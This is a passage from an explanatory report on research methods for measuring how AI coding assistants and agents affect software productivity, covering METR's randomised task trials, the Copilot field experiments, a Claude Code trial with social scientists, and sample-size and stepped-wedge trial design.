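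Raymond and Dillon measured hiring, not productivity. They estimate that Copilot reduced quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% among firms that adopted it because of a review, with no clear effect on departures or on the total number of technical staff in the first year. Lower hiring would make sense if each engineer produced more, but it does not show how much more. During the study, Copilot mainly offered code completion and chat, so the estimate does not cover autonomous agents.

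Simpler comparisons gave contradictory answers about whether AI reduced or increased employment. Firms that later adopted Copilot had expanded faster in 2021 and slowed more sharply in 2022. When Raymond and Dillon compared them with non-adopters before and after November 2022, technical hiring appeared to fall by 10.1%, while technical headcount appeared to rise by 6.7%. These results show that a firm's adoption date can be closely connected with its earlier growth, but they do not refute Chen and Stratton, who studied different tools and mainly different outcomes.

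The contract-review method has assumptions of its own.

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Firms with early and late reviews would otherwise have changed alike | They had similar industries, staff and hiring rates, but firms with early reviews were larger |
| Firms did not act in anticipation of a review | About 4% of the remaining firms adopted in each month before their review, with a jump in the month itself |
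| Reviews affected hiring only through Copilot | Reviews before the launch had no effect on technical hiring |
| Reviews did not delay adoption at any firm | Researchers cannot observe what each firm would have done without its review |
| The effect depends on whether a firm has adopted, not for how long | Researchers would need to know how the effect develops over time |

The difference in size arose because GitHub's sales staff earn more from large contracts and had approached the largest customers early in the year, and later reviews stayed in the same months. The dates were therefore not random, but the results stayed the same when Raymond and Dillon allowed large and small firms to follow different trends.

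The other assumptions could be a bigger problem in a study of software delivery. At reviews, firms also change their licences for other GitHub products, some of which might speed up development. The last assumption would be especially doubtful. He and colleagues found that the gain from coding tools grew with use, so firms that adopted a year ago could differ from firms that adopted last month.

The estimate also applies only to firms whose decision to buy Copilot depended on the review, which excludes firms that would have bought it at launch regardless and firms that refused it even at the review. Raymond and Dillon point out that software companies routinely sell new AI products through existing contracts, so researchers could use the same method for agents. To measure delivery, they would need to link the review dates to records of finished work, such as those Jellyfish collects.

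## Experiments that randomise tasks

GitHub's contract review dates made access to Copilot somewhat random, although the largest customers tended to have early dates. In an experiment, researchers can randomise access directly. METR did this for individual programming tasks between February and June 2025.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. These projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average, and worked as follows:

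1. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, splitting anything that would take more than about two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, submitted it for review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the time spent.

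On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These models were among the best in early 2025 but are far weaker than today's. On the other tasks, developers could not use generative AI at all, even for code completion.

### What the coin removes

Most developers worked both with and without AI, so a fast developer shortens the average task time in both conditions. Difficult tasks were equally likely to be assigned to either condition. Tasks in both conditions were done during the same months, so a change in a project's review rules would have affected them equally. Any remaining imbalance between the two groups of tasks is due to chance, which the confidence interval takes into account.

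AI could not inflate the number of tasks either, because developers wrote the task list before randomisation. Splitting one change into three pull requests would not have reduced the time a listed task took.

Randomising tasks does not control which developers join the trial or which tasks they list. After a task is assigned to a condition, a developer may abandon it, do it more thoroughly than planned or misjudge how long it took. If this happens more often under one condition, the comparison is biased. Developers also know whether they are using AI, which may change how they work.

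The trial compares tasks by whether they were randomly assigned to allow AI, so it measures the effect of allowing AI, known as an intention-to-treat effect. In a sample of screen recordings, developers did not prompt an AI model on 16% of the tasks that allowed AI, and they used AI on 3 of the 54 tasks that prohibited it.

### How forecasts reduce the noise

Some tasks take ten minutes and others take a day, and this variation can hide the effect of AI. Becker and colleagues reduced the problem by including the developer's forecast in their regression:

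log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + ε

AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI use and 0 if not, and ε is the part of the log time that the other terms don't explain. The duration ratio is e^β. The estimate of β was about 0.174, which gives a ratio of 1.19.

The uncertainty in β depends on the size of ε. With 136 tasks in one group and 110 in the other,

standard error of β ≈ standard deviation of ε × √(1/136 + 1/110)

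Forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6. If their logarithms also had a correlation of 0.6, the forecasts explained 0.6² = 36% of the variation in the logarithm of actual time. The standard deviation of ε was then √(1 − 0.36) = 80% of what it would have been without the forecasts. METR would have needed 246 / 0.64, or about 384, tasks to reach the same precision without them.

The regression also uses the forecasts to correct for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but they were also slightly harder. Their average forecast time without AI was 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the other group.

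The forecasts do not have to be accurate. If every developer had forecast half the true time, the error would have changed α but not β. In the studies that relied on an estimated baseline, halving the baseline would have halved the apparent saving in effort. Developers do have to make their forecasts before the toss, because a developer who already knew that AI was off limits might have forecast a longer time.

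### 19% longer, and a belief in 20% shorter

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Developers and outside experts had predicted that tasks would take less time with AI.

| Source | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the trial | −20% |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | −39% |
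| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The trial is stronger evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed than that AI slowed them down. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.079 for β, which puts the measured effect about two standard errors from zero and about five from the 20% saving the developers believed in. A slightly different result by chance could have made the slowdown statistically insignificant, but chance would be very unlikely to turn a true 20% saving into the measured slowdown.

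The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to cut the time by a third or more. They seem to have known where AI would help most while overestimating how much it would help overall.

A developer does each task either with AI or without it, never both, and so has to judge AI's effect on speed partly by how the work feels. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor, perhaps because they valued the ease. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI partly explains the mismatch between what developers believed and what was measured.

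### Explanations and objections

Developers were free to ignore AI, so it should not have slowed down anyone who knew when to stop using it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. The five were overoptimism about AI, developers' familiarity with the code, large and complex projects, unreliable AI output, and AI's lack of access to what maintainers know but have never written down.

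Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and wrote the code by hand. On tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as before a commit) for the first time, thought AI had saved them three hours. METR therefore warns against applying the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects, where AI could save a lot of time. The comparisons between kinds of task are only suggestive, because each one splits at most 246 tasks into smaller groups.

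METR's study had only 16 developers, but it randomised each task separately, so the number of tasks matters more for judging whether AI slowed down these particular people. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so one or two unusual people did not produce the result. It is harder to say whether the result applies to other developers. Treating the 16 as a random sample gives similar or somewhat wider intervals, but METR recruited them through its own contacts and by approaching active contributors, not at random.

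Becker and colleagues found little evidence that inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those with and without earlier experience slowed down by similar amounts. Leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI also made little difference.

The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which might mean that the others needed more practice. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. With both included, the estimated gain for experienced users falls to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether more practice would have helped.

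Becker and colleagues also checked for errors that could have arisen after they randomised the tasks. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished all their tasks still took 21% longer with AI. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the times developers reported.

Developers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The developers who reported expanding their tasks were slowed down less than the others. METR also could not rule out that the order in which developers did their tasks affected the results. If they did the tasks without AI while fresh and left the AI tasks for the evening, AI would look worse than it was.

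### The follow-up from August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Some of these projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
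| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, and the difference between returning and new developers could easily be due to chance. The change since the first trial is clearer. The duration ratio fell by 31%, from 1.19 for the original group to 0.82 for returning developers. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two estimates as independent, gives a range of 5% to 50% for the fall.

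That fall does not measure the progress of AI, because the trial's conditions had also changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why METR considers the new data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. Those who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the trial.

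Developers who did take part became selective about which tasks they submitted. In METR (2026)'s surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

METR thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new estimates probably understate the gain. But it considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

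### How withheld tasks hide a speedup

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. Six are ordinary tasks that take 1.8 hours each with AI. The other four suit the agent well and take half an hour each. With AI, all ten take 6 × 1.8 + 4 × 0.5 = 12.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 36%.

Now suppose the developer does not want to risk doing the four suitable tasks by hand, so submits only the other six. The coin flips divide these six fairly, and the experiment correctly measures a saving of 10% on them.

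| Suitable tasks withheld | Tasks submitted | Saving in total hours | Saving by METR's type of regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 36% | 46% |
| 2 of 4 | 8 | 26% | 35% |
| All 4 | 6 | 10% | 10% |

The last column is higher in the first two rows because a regression on logarithms averages proportional changes, which gives more weight to tasks with very large savings. Withholding those tasks therefore reduces the estimate further.

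A few missing tasks can change the estimated saving a lot. The saving for new developers was 4%. If one task in ten was missing, and AI would have cut the time for each missing task from 20 hours to two, including those tasks would have raised the regression estimate to 23%.

However, the 20 hours are one developer's guess, and developers badly overestimated their gains in the first trial. Some of the missing tasks may also be work that nobody would have done by hand, in which case counting the hours saved would overstate the value of those tasks. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which would limit the bias.

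### Unfinished tasks and unattended agents

Withheld tasks never enter the randomisation, so the two groups remain comparable. In the follow-up, some tasks were also lost after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

Suppose each group contains three one-hour tasks and one five-hour task, and AI halves the time for all of them. The average is two hours without AI and one hour with it. If the developer abandons the five-hour task without AI, the average for that group falls to one hour, and AI appears to save no time. The regression can correct for this if the developer forecast five hours for the abandoned task. But if the developer expected it to take one hour, the regression can't correct for its absence, because the forecasts don't show that a hard task is missing.

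Agents also made working time hard to define. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else until it had finished. Suppose a task would take a developer an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions, leaves it running for 50 minutes and then checks the result for 15 minutes. The task takes 25% longer with the agent if elapsed time is counted (75 minutes instead of 60), but 58% less time if only the developer's own work on it is counted (25 minutes).

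If some developers report the first figure and others the second, the average has no clear meaning. Waiting time can also affect the comparison group. A developer who spends the 50 minutes on a task that does not allow AI may do it more slowly because of the interruptions, which would make AI look better.

Some developers told METR that the finished work also differed, for example in code quality or the amount of testing and documentation. Comparing completion times shows no gain when a task takes the same time but comes with better tests.

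### Differences between tasks and developers

METR published the data, and a blogger, TFD (2026), reanalysed them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to see how much the effect varied. The estimated time saving was 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This resembles the first trial, where AI performed best on the tasks where developers expected it to help most.

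TFD also estimated an effect for each developer, using a model that pulls individual estimates towards the average. The largest estimated time saving was 25%. TFD gives no confidence intervals for either analysis, and it chose the one-hour threshold partly because that threshold produced a large difference between the two kinds of task.

To get a rough idea of the effect of selection, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. The calculation can be approximated with the published figures:

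- Tasks on which developers expected a large saving had a 7-point advantage, so adding them as the missing half raises 6% to the average of 6% and 13%, or 9.5%.
- The same adjustment for the developer with the largest saving gives the average of 25% and 32%, or 28.5%.
- The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%, close to TFD's own figure of 20%.

TFD presents this as an illustration, not a correction. Assuming that half the tasks are missing is probably too strong, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. But the missing tasks may have had larger savings than any in the data, so 20% is not an upper limit.

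### The same assignment for everyone

Researchers can prevent developers from choosing their tasks by giving everyone the same one. Nobody can do the same task afresh twice, so the researchers randomly assign which developers get AI.

The best-known example is the 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot by Peng and colleagues, described in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without. Copilot offered only code completion then. Becker and colleagues object that such a basic server is unlike most software work. Models have also probably seen many similar programs in their training data.

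With a fixed task, participants all face the same difficulty and can't withhold the parts that suit AI, and researchers can test every solution the same way. A session of a few hours is also easier to supervise than weeks of ordinary work.

However, the result comes from a single task, and AI may be unusually good at web servers. A fixed task also has to make sense to a newcomer, so it doesn't draw on the kind of knowledge METR's developers had built up over five years. Their familiarity with the code reduced the benefit of AI, so a trial with newcomers would tend to find a larger gain. The meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues likewise found much larger effects in laboratories than in companies or open-source projects.

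A single session also misses later maintenance, but researchers can add a second stage to measure it. Borg and colleagues did this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. They had no experience of how the original developers worked.

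People who inherited AI-assisted code finished slightly faster than those who inherited code written without AI, and their own code scored slightly higher on an automated measure of quality. Neither difference was statistically significant overall. The trial therefore found no sign that AI made code harder for the next developer to work on, although it could have missed a small effect.

Borg and colleagues describe only the second phase as a randomised controlled trial, so the maintenance result is better supported than the 30.7% figure. Nobody in the first phase handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Code written entirely by an agent could be harder to maintain, particularly if the developer responsible for it has barely read it.

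Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this possibility with 54 computer science students, who built a variant of noughts and crosses as a website. The researchers randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built more accurate websites in less time, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could review every edit.

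All the students then extended their websites using only the chatbot for help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first websites were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

Randomisation no longer protects that last comparison from bias, because a student who built an excellent website with the chatbot is probably a better programmer than one who did so with the agent, and so more likely to extend it successfully. The results on comprehension do not depend on this adjustment.

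*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes engineers in industry who tried agents on set tasks on two days. Only one task went as well or better with an agent on both days, and it consisted of highly repetitive code that the engineers already understood. Inexperience with agents was a major factor in the results, and the gap in code quality narrowed between the two days. A one-afternoon trial could therefore underestimate what people gain after some practice.

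### METR's other options

After the follow-up, METR listed six ways to continue its research.

| Approach | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people would accept working without AI | Higher cost per hour, and little time to observe normal work |
| Data from ordinary work | Covers people and tasks that experiments miss | No chance assignment |
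| Questionnaires | Quick, and can include questions about value | People misjudge their own gains |
| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold a task | The task may be unlike real work |
| Tests of agents working alone | Show which tasks agents can complete | Do not measure how much faster a person becomes |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people may refuse to join, and chance differences between people add noise |

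METR had published its study of Claude Code transcripts a week before this list, and released its survey of technical workers in May 2026. In November 2026 it published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot in which all participants had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

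People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a 1.8x speedup. Everyone had AI, so nobody had to work without it. Setting the limit in active human time also works when agents run unattended, because the time an agent spends working alone doesn't count toward the limit.

The pilot measures how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, not how much faster they work than without AI. If a separate trial found that Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as working without AI on the same script, the two results together would suggest that Fable 5 made them about 3.6 times as fast. Multiplying the results would not be reliable for a different task, because a newer model may be far better at speeding up a script but only slightly better at fixing a bug in a large old codebase.

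## Experiments that randomise people, teams or the order of a rollout

METR's options for future research included randomising developers instead of tasks. A company can do this by randomly choosing which developers may use the agent for several months. Researchers can then count all the work that both groups finish in that time, but they need many participants because output varies greatly from person to person.

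### Offering an agent and using it

Suppose a company has 200 developers who would each merge 10 pull requests a month without an agent and 14 with one. It offers the agent to 100 of them, chosen at random. Some of those 100 ignore the offer, and some developers in the control group get an agent another way.

| | Offered the agent | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| People who use an agent | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
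| Average pull requests a month | 12.4 | 10.4 |

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as randomly assigned, here 2.0 pull requests. The comparison includes the 40 people who never opened the agent. Excluding them would reintroduce selection bias, because people chose whether to use the agent.

To estimate the effect of using the agent, researchers divide by the difference in use, much as Raymond and Dillon did with GitHub's contract reviews:

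effect of use = intention-to-treat effect / (share of offered group using it − share of controls using it)

Here that is 2.0 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 4.0, the true gain. The calculation assumes that the offer changes output only through use of the agent. If the offer came with a course on software testing, the estimate of the agent's effect would also include any effect of the course.

As with the contract reviews, the scaled-up figure applies only to people whose use depended on the offer. It is also no stronger evidence than the unscaled estimate, because dividing by 0.5 doubles both the estimate and its standard error.

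### Three trials of code completion

Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer ran randomised trials of GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 4,867 developers and was published in the journal *Management Science* in 2026. Using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks, measured as pull requests, by an estimated 26%.

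| Company | Developers | Gain among users | 95% interval | Weight in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| All three | 4,867 | 26% | 6% to 46% | 100% |

The intervals and weights come from the published standard errors. The manufacturer accounted for 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, because it invited everyone within six weeks, which left little time to compare teams with and without Copilot.

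Microsoft's trial lasted eight months, but for most of that time few people in the group offered Copilot used it. Only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, and in April the company ended the trial early because people in the control group were asking for Copilot too. The groups' use of Copilot therefore differed substantially for only a few weeks.

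The intention-to-treat estimates are correspondingly small. Cui and colleagues found that people offered Copilot at Microsoft and Accenture completed 4.7% more pull requests in the periods before the control groups gained access, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Scaling this up to estimate the effect of using Copilot gives 20.2%, with a standard error of 14.4 points. Neither figure is statistically significant. The 26% estimate comes from a method that also uses later data and gives more weight to weeks in which the groups' use of Copilot differed most.

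Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, the estimated effect was a 39% fall, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main result because the records of who used Copilot were incomplete, but they report that including it would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

The researchers also estimated the gain by difference-in-differences, comparing developers who had adopted Copilot with those who had not, regardless of their randomly assigned group. This gave 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% in the experiment, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. The experimental estimates are noisy, so chance may explain part of these gaps. But if self-selection caused them, it lowered the estimate at Microsoft and raised it at Accenture, and a researcher with only the observational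 data would not have known whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

None of this is evidence about agents, because Copilot offered only code completion during the trials.

### Claude Code for 400 social scientists

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial of a coding agent in universities. Researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, access to Claude Code. In their recruitment notice, Lyttelton and Wilmers, who ran the study at MIT, said that half of the participants would get two months' access and that follow-up surveys would take place after three and six months.

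After six months, the people with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the controls but had not submitted or posted more papers. This resembles the results for software firms, where agents increased the amount of code more than finished work. It is weaker evidence of a bottleneck, though, because six months is a short time to start and finish a paper. Projects are also easy to start, and some of the extra ones may never produce a paper.

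The participants were academics who analyse data, so the 14% does not carry over to professional software teams. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, donated the accounts and funded the study together with the Gates Foundation. A seller would not choose to publish the disappointing result for papers. The result for projects deserves more caution, because participants reported their own work and knew whether they had received a free subscription.

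Many people in the control group also used AI. In Anthropic's baseline survey, 81% of respondents had already used generative AI for research, and regular use of coding agents among the social scientists surveyed rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. The treatment and control groups therefore differed less in their use of AI than they would have if the controls had used none.

| Used AI for | Offered Claude Code | Controls | Gap |
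|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% | 9 points |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% | 7 points |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% | 11 points |

Suppose AI lets people clean 30% more data in the same time. If everyone in one group used it and nobody in the other did, the groups' output would differ by 30%. If 34% of one group and 25% of the other used it, the difference would be about 2.5% (1.102 / 1.075), and a trial would need more than a hundred times as many people to detect it.

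The figures in the table can't be scaled up to correct for this. Dividing the 14% rise in projects by the 9-point gap in AI use would give an implausible gain of 156%. Someone who would have cleaned data with a chatbot anyway may get more done with Claude Code, but the gap doesn't reflect that change because they count as an AI user in either group. The correct divisor is the difference in use of coding agents. If that were 30 points, the gain among people who used an agent because of the offer would be about 47%.

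The study also followed around 250 researchers who had adopted agents on their own. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work higher. Comparing these volunteers with everyone else would have suggested that agents help with finished research too, though the volunteers had also had longer to learn to use them.

### Few trials with professional developers

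No published trial seems to have randomised professional developers' access to coding agents in their ordinary work for months at a time. In late 2025, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) called human studies of agentic coding "emerging but sparse". The blogger Thomas (2026), who says he is neither a developer nor a scientist, searched for evidence in August 2026. In *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, he counted four randomised studies of language models in software development, with four different results, and concluded that none of the evidence extended to delivery.

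The best evidence on how agents affect a company's delivery still comes from comparisons in which people or firms chose when to adopt them. The existing randomised trials address other questions. METR's November 2026 pilot compared two models, so everyone had AI. Anthropic tested in a randomised trial with software developers whether AI assistance prevents people from building their skills.

### How many people a trial needs

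A standard formula gives the size of a trial with two equal groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of log output, and δ is the log of the ratio the trial should detect. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

If σ is 0.8, someone one standard deviation above the median produces 2.2 times the median output. For a 20% rise in output, δ is log(1.2), or 0.182, and the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.0332, about 300 people per group.

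If the company assigns whole teams, it needs more people, because teammates share a manager, a codebase and deadlines. With teams of m people and a correlation of ρ between teammates' output, the number must rise by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises 300 people to about 570.

| Trial | People per group |
|---|---|
| Individuals, 20% rise | 300 |
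| Teams of ten, 20% rise | 570 |
| Individuals, 10% rise | 1,100 |
| Individuals, 20% rise among users, use differs by 50 points | 1,200 |
| Teams of ten, 20% rise among users, use differs by 50 points | 2,300 |
| Individuals, 20% rise, adjusted for earlier output | 150 |

The last row uses an assumed correlation of 0.7 between people's output before and during the trial. Adjusting for earlier output then removes about half of the variance. This is usually the easiest improvement to make, since companies already have the records. METR's trial adjusted for developers' forecasts, which also removed part of the variance.

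Larger teams are a poor substitute for more teams, because they do not remove errors that teammates share. In this example, each group needs at least 30 teams even if every team has hundreds of members.

The formula also shows that a trial can easily miss a moderate effect. With 400 people in each group and the same spread, a trial would detect a true rise of 10% only about 40% of the time. If the number of papers varies as much among social scientists, Anthropic's trial, which found no extra papers, could have missed a useful gain.

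The formula uses the logarithm of output, which is undefined when output is zero. Cui and colleagues found that developers completed a pull request in only 37% of the recorded weeks at Microsoft and 13% at Accenture. A trial using this method would therefore have to add up each person's output over several months.

### Colleagues in the same review queue

Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start, but the groups can still affect each other afterwards, which statisticians call interference. For example, the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found also affect developers in the control group who share reviewers with agent users.

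A hypothetical team has ten developers who each submit 10 pull requests a month, and its reviewers can handle at most 100 a month. Five developers, chosen at random, get an agent and submit 15 each. The team now submits 125, but the reviewers still merge only 100. If they accept the same proportion from everyone, developers with the agent merge 12 each and controls merge 8 each. The experiment shows a gain of 50%, although the team merges no more than before.

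Now suppose an experiment randomly assigns whole teams, each with its own reviewers, to work with or without agents. A team with agents submits 150 pull requests and a team without them submits 100, but each team merges 100. The comparison correctly finds no gain in merged work.

Interference can also hide a gain if agent users help colleagues in the control group, for example by showing them how to install the agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues advise companies to let employees see that their coworkers are using agents. That is sensible in a rollout, but in a trial it would lead people in the control group to start using the agent.

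Randomising whole teams reduces these problems but gives less precise estimates. In Microsoft's Copilot trial, 616 people were randomised individually and 1,130 in teams that averaged 6.2 members. If teammates' outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, those 1,130 people would provide about as much information as 740 randomised individually.

Teams can still interfere with each other if they share a codebase or a security reviewer. A company could assign entire departments instead, but few companies have 60 departments. To measure the interference, it can give the agent to everyone in some teams, half the members of others and nobody in the rest. It can then compare people without the agent in the half-equipped teams with people in the teams where nobody has it. The difference measures how much users affect their colleagues.

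### Chance decides who goes first

Some managers will let their teams wait for the tool but not go without it. In a stepped-wedge design, every team gets the tool, but the order in which they get it is random. A company with twelve teams might randomly assign them to four waves of three, with a new wave starting each month. Teams still waiting serve as the comparison group for those that have started.

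The manufacturer in Cui and colleagues' study chose this design because its managers would not delay Copilot for a full control group. The waves were too close together, which resulted in an interval from −30% to 138%. Waves should be far enough apart for people to learn the agent and for their work to reach the outcome the company measures. If a feature takes three months to release, the company will learn almost nothing about releases from weekly waves.

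Analysts of a stepped-wedge trial do not have to assume parallel trends, as they would with an ordinary staged rollout. They still have to compare teams within the same month and avoid using early adopters as controls. Every team has the agent after the last wave, so the design cannot measure effects that take years to appear.

### Six orders for three teams

Because the order is random, researchers can test the result without assuming that output follows a normal distribution or that successive months are independent. Suppose three teams draw lots to decide which starts using an agent in February, which in March and which in April. The table shows merged pull requests per developer, with an asterisk for months with the agent.

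| Team | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14* | 15* | 15* |
| B | 10 | 10 | 14* | 15* |
| C | 10 | 11 | 11 | 15* |

Only February and March allow a comparison. In February, A merged 3.5 more pull requests than the average of B and C. In March, A and B averaged 3.5 more than C. The estimated effect is therefore 3.5 pull requests.

If the agent had no effect on any team in any month, each team's results would have been the same whatever the rollout order. The researcher can therefore keep the results fixed and recalculate the estimated effect for every order that the random draw could have produced.

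| Order of starting | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (actual) | +3.5 |
| A, C, B | +1.25 |
| B, A, C | +0.5 |
| C, A, B | −1.0 |
| C, B, A | −1.75 |
| B, C, A | −2.5 |

The p-value is the share of orders that give an estimate at least as far from zero as the actual one. Here it is 1/6, or 0.17, which is the lowest possible value with three teams and three start dates, however large the agent's effect. Taller would have faced the same limit if it had randomly chosen when each of its three projects moved to Chiron. Four projects with four dates allow 24 orders, so the p-value could be as low as 1/24, or 0.042.

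Twelve teams in four waves of three allow far more:

12! / (3! × 3! × 3! × 3!) = 369,600

Researchers don't need to try every possible order. *Novel Methods for the Analysis of Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials* (2019) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw a large random sample of orders and calculate the share that give an estimate at least as extreme as the real one. To get a confidence interval, researchers subtract a supposed effect, such as 2 pull requests, from the figure for every month with the agent and run the test again. The interval contains every supposed effect that the test does not reject.

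Changing the rollout order leaves each team's results in sequence, so serial dependence does not produce the false positives it produced for Bertrand and colleagues' imaginary laws. A trial with many possible orders may still fail to detect an effect. If there are only twelve teams and their output swings widely from month to month, many orders will produce estimates as large as the one from the actual order.

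*A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator for Randomized Stepped-Wedge and Observational Staggered Adoption Settings* (2024) applies the same test to non-randomised rollouts by treating their order as random. That is a strong assumption for coding agents, because the most enthusiastic teams tend to adopt them first.

Teams may also ignore their assigned dates. The test is still a valid test of the effect of offering the agent, as long as it uses the randomly assigned dates. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) extends such tests to trials in which people do not follow their assignment, with an application to palliative care.

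### Decisions to make before the draw

Accenture's trial shows why researchers should name their main outcome in advance. Among Copilot users, the number of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) rose by an estimated 92%, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Pull requests rose by 18% and commits fell by 4%, though neither change was statistically significant. A researcher who chose the main outcome after seeing these results could use the rise in builds to argue that Copilot helped, or the lower success rate to argue that it did harm.

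The three companies ran their trials to make business decisions, and nobody registered an analysis plan first. The public registry entry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from October 2024, ten months after the last trial ended, so readers cannot check the published analysis against an earlier plan. Late registration doesn't imply that anyone picked the best result, and Cui and colleagues report several unflattering ones.

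For a trial of agents, the plan should settle at least these points:

- the main outcome, as close to the customer as the records allow, and the date on which counting stops
- the unit that chance assigns, and the treatment of people who leave or change teams
- the agent, model and settings on offer, and what the controls may use instead
- which events the company will log, for both groups

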